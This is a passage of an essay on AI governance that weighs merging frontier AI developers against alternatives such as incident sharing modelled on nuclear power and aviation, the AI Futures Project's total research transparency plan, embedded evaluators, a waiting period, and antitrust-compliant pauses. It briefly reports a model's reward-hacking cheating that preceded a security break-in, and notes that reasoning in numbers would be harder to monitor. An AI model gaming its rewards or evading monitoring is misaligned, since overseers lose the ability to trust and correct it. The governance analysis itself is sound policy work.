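Developers can measure diversity and select for it. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models by how much a compression program could shorten their combined answers, which reveals shared patterns in their writing. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. A developer could choose human reviewers similarly, by giving candidates cases with known faults and appointing people who miss different ones. Either a merged project or a separate company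 could do this, but it would work only for kinds of fault that somebody already knows how to plant.

### Same methods, different incentives

Two organisations can use the same methods and still have different incentives. The Los Alamos scientists who questioned Livermore's X-ray laser had much the same training as the people who designed it, but Los Alamos had not staked its reputation on the laser. If competing AI companies share most of their methods, a merger may do more harm by removing their different incentives than by removing their different methods.

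An invented example separates the two. Suppose a developer's reviewers notice 80 percent of its serious mistakes, but its managers act on only half of what the reviewers report, because the other half would be too embarrassing or expensive to fix. The developer could add a second internal team that also notices 80 percent and reports to the same managers. Alternatively, a competitor could notice 80 percent and publish nine tenths of what it found. The chance that a mistake is either acted on or made public would be:

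| | Second internal team | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Notices exactly the same mistakes | 40% | 76% |
| Notices mistakes independently | 48% | 83% |

A competitor with identical methods does much better than an internal team with completely independent ones, because the main problem here is that managers don't act on reports. If they always did, the competitor would add nothing unless it noticed different mistakes. Incentives therefore matter most for faults that people see but would prefer to ignore, and methods for those nobody has noticed.

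A separate organisation can also act without persuading a majority. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)* tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right 98.4 percent of the time, but a majority vote was right only 84.3 percent of the time, worse than the best single model. When the models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer. A lone expert inside a merged project could be outvoted in the same way, whereas a competitor that disagreed could publish a warning or build its own system differently. Everyone else would still have difficulty knowing which dissenter to believe.

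Competitors do not always have an incentive to report each other's faults accurately, however. A company that finds a fault in a rival's model may have the same fault in its own, and would then have less reason to publicise it. The more methods the companies share, the more often this will happen. A competitor may also exaggerate a rival's faults to win customers. Academics, journalists and regulators have no frontier model to protect or sell, so they may be more willing to expose a fault that the whole industry shares.

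The example also assumes that the competitor can see mistakes as well as the developer's reviewers can. Competitors usually see only the finished product. If the competitor noticed 10 percent of the mistakes, all of which the reviewers had also noticed, its scrutiny would raise the chance of a response or publication only from 40 percent to about 45 percent. After a merger, the competitor's staff could examine the training records and unreleased models, but they would have less to gain from reporting what they found.

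## Could separate projects get the same benefits without merging?

A merger would turn competitors who might expose mistakes into colleagues, so it has to offer something that separate companies couldn't get otherwise. A law could limit the companies' speed and so give them time for slow checks. They could share incident records or open their research to one another's experts, and a regulator could order them all to stop. The nuclear power and aviation industries have tried some of these measures.

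### Nuclear plants and airlines

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a similar reactor. The operators there made the same mistake but corrected it in time, and nobody passed a clear warning to Three Mile Island.

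By the end of 1979, the companies that owned American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. INPO collects reports of faults, works out which ones matter elsewhere and warns the other owners. It also inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include engineers on loan from other companies. It doesn't publish its grades, but the industry's shared insurer takes them into account when setting premiums.

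Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners made more money when their reactors kept running. INPO has also missed serious faults. Neither it nor the government regulator noticed acid eating through the steel lid of the Davis-Besse reactor before workers found the damage in 2002, when only a thin lining was left to hold in the coolant.

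INPO has no power to close a plant. It criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without much effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and INPO's criticism then helped force out the owner's top executives.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. A United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally doesn't penalise people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

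From the late 1990s, airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA also worked together to identify the main causes of fatal accidents and agree on remedies. The FAA says the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. Better cockpit warning systems explain some of that drop, although the joint effort helped spread them.

Shared records are useful only if somebody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and airliners near that airport in just over three years of existing records.

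AI companies have a modest equivalent of INPO. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In March 2025 the Forum announced an agreement to share information, but little is public about how the agreement works. The Forum didn't alert those four companies to the break-ins during their security tests, probably because at least some of them hadn't noticed their own. Inspections like INPO's might have helped more than reports like INPO's, because its inspectors go to a plant and look for faults that the owner hasn't found.

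### Opening nearly all the research

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for total research transparency goes much further than sharing incident reports. Companies would remain separate, but the public could see nearly all frontier research as it happened. The proposal is part of the group's plan A, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and need to check each other's compliance.

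It separates two kinds of data centre. Inference data centres run finished models for customers. They accept any request, but they run only approved models and let out only the models' verified answers. In research data centres, companies train models and run experiments. The companies would still own these centres but would group them on shared campuses, where American and Chinese auditors would make sure that each company logged its work. The logs would go into three databases:

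- **A sealed database** would hold the model weights, records of the models' internal activity, and some of the training data and settings. Nobody could read it directly, including the company's own researchers.
- **An internal database** would hold everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from it.
- **A public database** would record whatever entered or left the research centre, including the answers to those requests.

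Information could leave at only about one megabyte per second, and an auction would decide whose requests went first. At that speed, 100 megabytes of code would take less than two minutes to send, but a two-terabyte set of model weights would take 23 days, even if nobody else used the connection. Ideas could therefore spread quickly, while stealing a model would take weeks. The thief would also have to disguise the data, because a copy of everything sent out would be public.

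Under the proposal, anyone could also buy computing time in a research centre and run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as the company's own researchers. A professor who suspected a fault could test for it without joining the company or getting its lawyers' approval. This would give more people access than a merger, which would limit it to the project's staff.

The AI Futures Project also expects openness to weaken the motive to race. AI companies' main advantage over their rivals is their methods, and a company gains little from finding a better method first if everyone can read it immediately. For example, a model that reasons in numbers instead of readable text would be harder to monitor. Many researchers would regret that change, but each company has a reason to work on it in case a competitor does. If all research were open, companies could see that nobody was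 working on it. If only government auditors could see the research, a company could still gain an advantage from the method, and would have a reason to persuade the auditors that it was safe.

The 2013 race model suggests that sharing methods could increase the danger, because it makes teams more equal and close races are the most dangerous. With two teams, no knowledge of capabilities, and both μ (how much skill matters) and e (how much teams mind losing) set to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If sharing halved μ and changed nothing else, the chance would rise to 75 percent. If sharing also cut e to 0.25, because the loser would have the same methods as the winner, both teams would choose total safety. Openness could therefore make the race worse unless it makes teams mind losing much less. Companies with equal methods might still mind losing if, for instance, they were competing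 over computing power. The AI Futures Project proposes that governments limit the pace directly, with openness as a second layer of defence.

### How much would leak?

The main cost is that secret projects could copy the published algorithms. The AI Futures Project compared four options and estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak under each:

| Option | Who could examine the research | Progress that would leak |
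|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Anyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a secure site, with edited reports for everyone else | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who can't leave the site or send information out | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale AI research would be illegal | None, because there would be no new algorithms |

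The figure for total transparency is below 100 percent partly because some progress comes from better training data, much of which would stay secret. The group calls the estimates very rough and says its members are not security experts.

If the estimates are about right, filtering is a poor compromise. It would keep most experts from examining the research directly, but leaks would still be about 70 percent of what they would be under full openness, because researchers who go home at night can remember an algorithm. Algorithmic security would prevent most leaks, but the people on the site would have to find every flawed assumption in their safety cases without outside help. This is the same monoculture problem, and it could arise even if several companies shared the site. The AI Futures Project prefers full openness because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects.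 It would reduce the damage from leaks mainly by limiting how many new algorithms anyone develops.

### Would it work?

Ajeya Cotra, who dealt with the companies' redactions while working on METR's Frontier Risk Report, strongly supports the idea. Outside scientists wouldn't have to guess in advance which facts would matter, and they could discuss what they saw with anyone. Checking whether a company was following a rule would be almost trivial, because people could look for themselves. Cotra thinks competitors' researchers would be especially good at this, since they have the expertise and a reason to speak up. But governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects a weaker system built on outside audits, and is most hopeful about placing evaluators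 inside companies.

The AI Futures Project expects opposition from the leading companies and much of the US government. It concedes that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, because they couldn't hide the results. Aviation relies on confidentiality to avoid this problem. Automatic logs don't depend on people admitting mistakes, but a company could still run fewer tests. Outsiders could run the missing tests if they could afford the computing time.

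Another objection is that the plan has detailed rules for inspecting research but no procedure for deciding what to ban when the American and Chinese governments disagree. Each could destroy the other's AI chips but would lose its own, so a dispute over a training method might turn into a military crisis. Members of the group reply that even a loosely structured agreement would improve on the present situation, and that they would welcome a better procedure. Without one, openness helps people notice an error and find its cause but doesn't settle what to do about it. A single project would at least have a board to decide that.

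Critics also doubt that China would want the deal, since it might expect to catch up without one. The group answers that the United States would then have more reason to want the deal. Others complain that the plan commits governments to too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. The group replies that slowing down would add about ten years for experiments, and that academics as well as companies could see the evidence. That reply is good if AI could soon cause irreversible harm, but much weaker if the danger is remote, because holding back a technology also prevents people from learning by using it.

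Some technical critics would rather have a model's weights than its code and data. Several methods for examining a model need only the weights, and the training code may show little about what the model learned through rewards. The group intuitively prefers the code and data, but acknowledges that people couldn't read most of the training data and would need AIs to audit it. The right to experiment on models inside the research centres would meet part of the critics' objection, provided it covered the tools they want to use.

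### Evaluators, tests and a waiting period

The proposals that Amodei made in November 2026 would let companies keep their methods secret but require them to admit outsiders. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
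- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. The government could block a model's release, internal use or training if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. It might take the form of a waiting period before a much stronger model could help to build its successors.
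- Further rules would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

In September, Amodei compared the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, so they could follow up on something odd without first drafting a formal question. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Like METR's investigators, they would need a secure right to publish.

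Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. A wait delays the next model by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the older model. Suppose the next model needs 120 days of work at the current pace, and using the newest model would double that pace. Without a wait, the work takes 60 days. With a 14-day wait, researchers finish 14 days' worth at the old pace and the other 106 days' worth in 53 days, for a total of 67 days, which is only a week longer. A 90-day wait would add 45 days. Both delays are far shorter than the years of delay in Gan's race model, but even two weeks would give evaluators time to examine a model before researchers used it to help build the next one.

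Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. This delay and OpenAI's pauses show that competing companies can sometimes put off work for weeks. But Amodei doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough, because a single company that refused to join in could still endanger the public.

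The White House accord of September is voluntary. Amodei's proposals would bind every frontier company, but Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they have met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to regulate AI, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

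### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Without a new law, companies that agree to slow down together may violate the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, but weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Much safety cooperation would probably pass that test. A joint pause is harder to defend, because a court could easily see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output. Even OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it might count as such an agreement if OpenAI acted on it. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may also be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their 2025 tests of each other's models to public ones.

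In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. They claim this could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) points out that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Whatever the court decides, the case gives executives a reason to say less to one another about safety.

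AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is reasonable, since a broad exemption could also protect an agreement to keep prices high.

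A narrower exemption would be easier to defend. Felstead notes that an existing law on joint research gives companies some protection but excludes agreements to limit output. Congress could extend that protection to pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. A 2015 law already lets competitors share information about cyberattacks, and it could serve as a model for sharing information about AI incidents. Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan before they carry it out. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies.

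American law also restricts mergers that would substantially reduce competition, so none of this makes a merger the easier option. If Congress passed a law requiring a pause, the companies would not need an agreement with one another.

### One project for pretraining

One suggestion in the discussion of Forethought's note is to merge only part of the work. A single, closely monitored project would do all frontier pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. It would also test the models for catastrophic risks, and do only the later training those two jobs required. More than five companies would then adapt the models and sell products based on them. The project couldn't sell services to the public or use its AI for political lobbying, so it would have less power than a full monopoly.

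If one project pretrained the models and several companies built products on them, Western companies would no longer race to pretrain larger models, and one authority could halt pretraining. The companies would depend on the project's models, so they would have a commercial reason to complain about faults. If they could examine the models closely and refuse to use a bad one, they would be demanding customers, as the Navy is for its shipbuilders. But they couldn't switch to another supplier, and a hidden flaw from pretraining could end up in every company's products.

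It may also be hard to keep the dangerous work inside the project. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, and OpenAI found that this later stage had reinforced the cheating that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. Companies could go on racing at that stage if they remained free to do as much reinforcement learning as they liked, but if the project took it over too, the project would differ little from an ordinary merger. The suggestion also comes with the caveat that more work is needed to see whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

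### What only a merger provides

A binding speed limit would relieve competitive pressure and allow time for slow checks without changing who owns the projects. It would have to be enforced against cheating. Merging all the developers would reduce the need for enforcement, since teams with one owner have less to gain by hiding their progress.

Total transparency would give more people access to models and training records than a merger would. If governments reject total transparency, embedded evaluators and compulsory incident reports could provide only part of that access. A merged project that let its researchers see one another's work would then be better able to find the causes of faults, though strict secrecy could remove this advantage.

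A regulator can also stop many owners at once. On 11 September 2001 the FAA ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land, and controllers got about 4,500 of them down in roughly two and a half hours. They had the legal authority, and they could see nearly all the aircraft on radar. An AI regulator would need similar authority and a similar ability to monitor data centres. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary decisions. That makes sense for a product release, but an emergency would require a temporary order with immediate effect.

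The head of a merged AGI project could redirect its work much more easily than a regulator could redirect separate companies. The head could act as quickly as Oppenheimer did when he redirected Los Alamos, for instance by moving half the computers from capabilities research to the people investigating a strange result, based only on a hunch. A regulator would usually have to show that a company had broken a rule, and competitors who volunteered to help might withhold their best staff.

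Quick control over every project's staff and computers is probably the only benefit that requires merging. This control is most valuable after somebody has noticed a fault and has some idea who could fix it. It doesn't help anyone notice the fault, and a mistaken leader could use it to move everybody onto the wrong approach.
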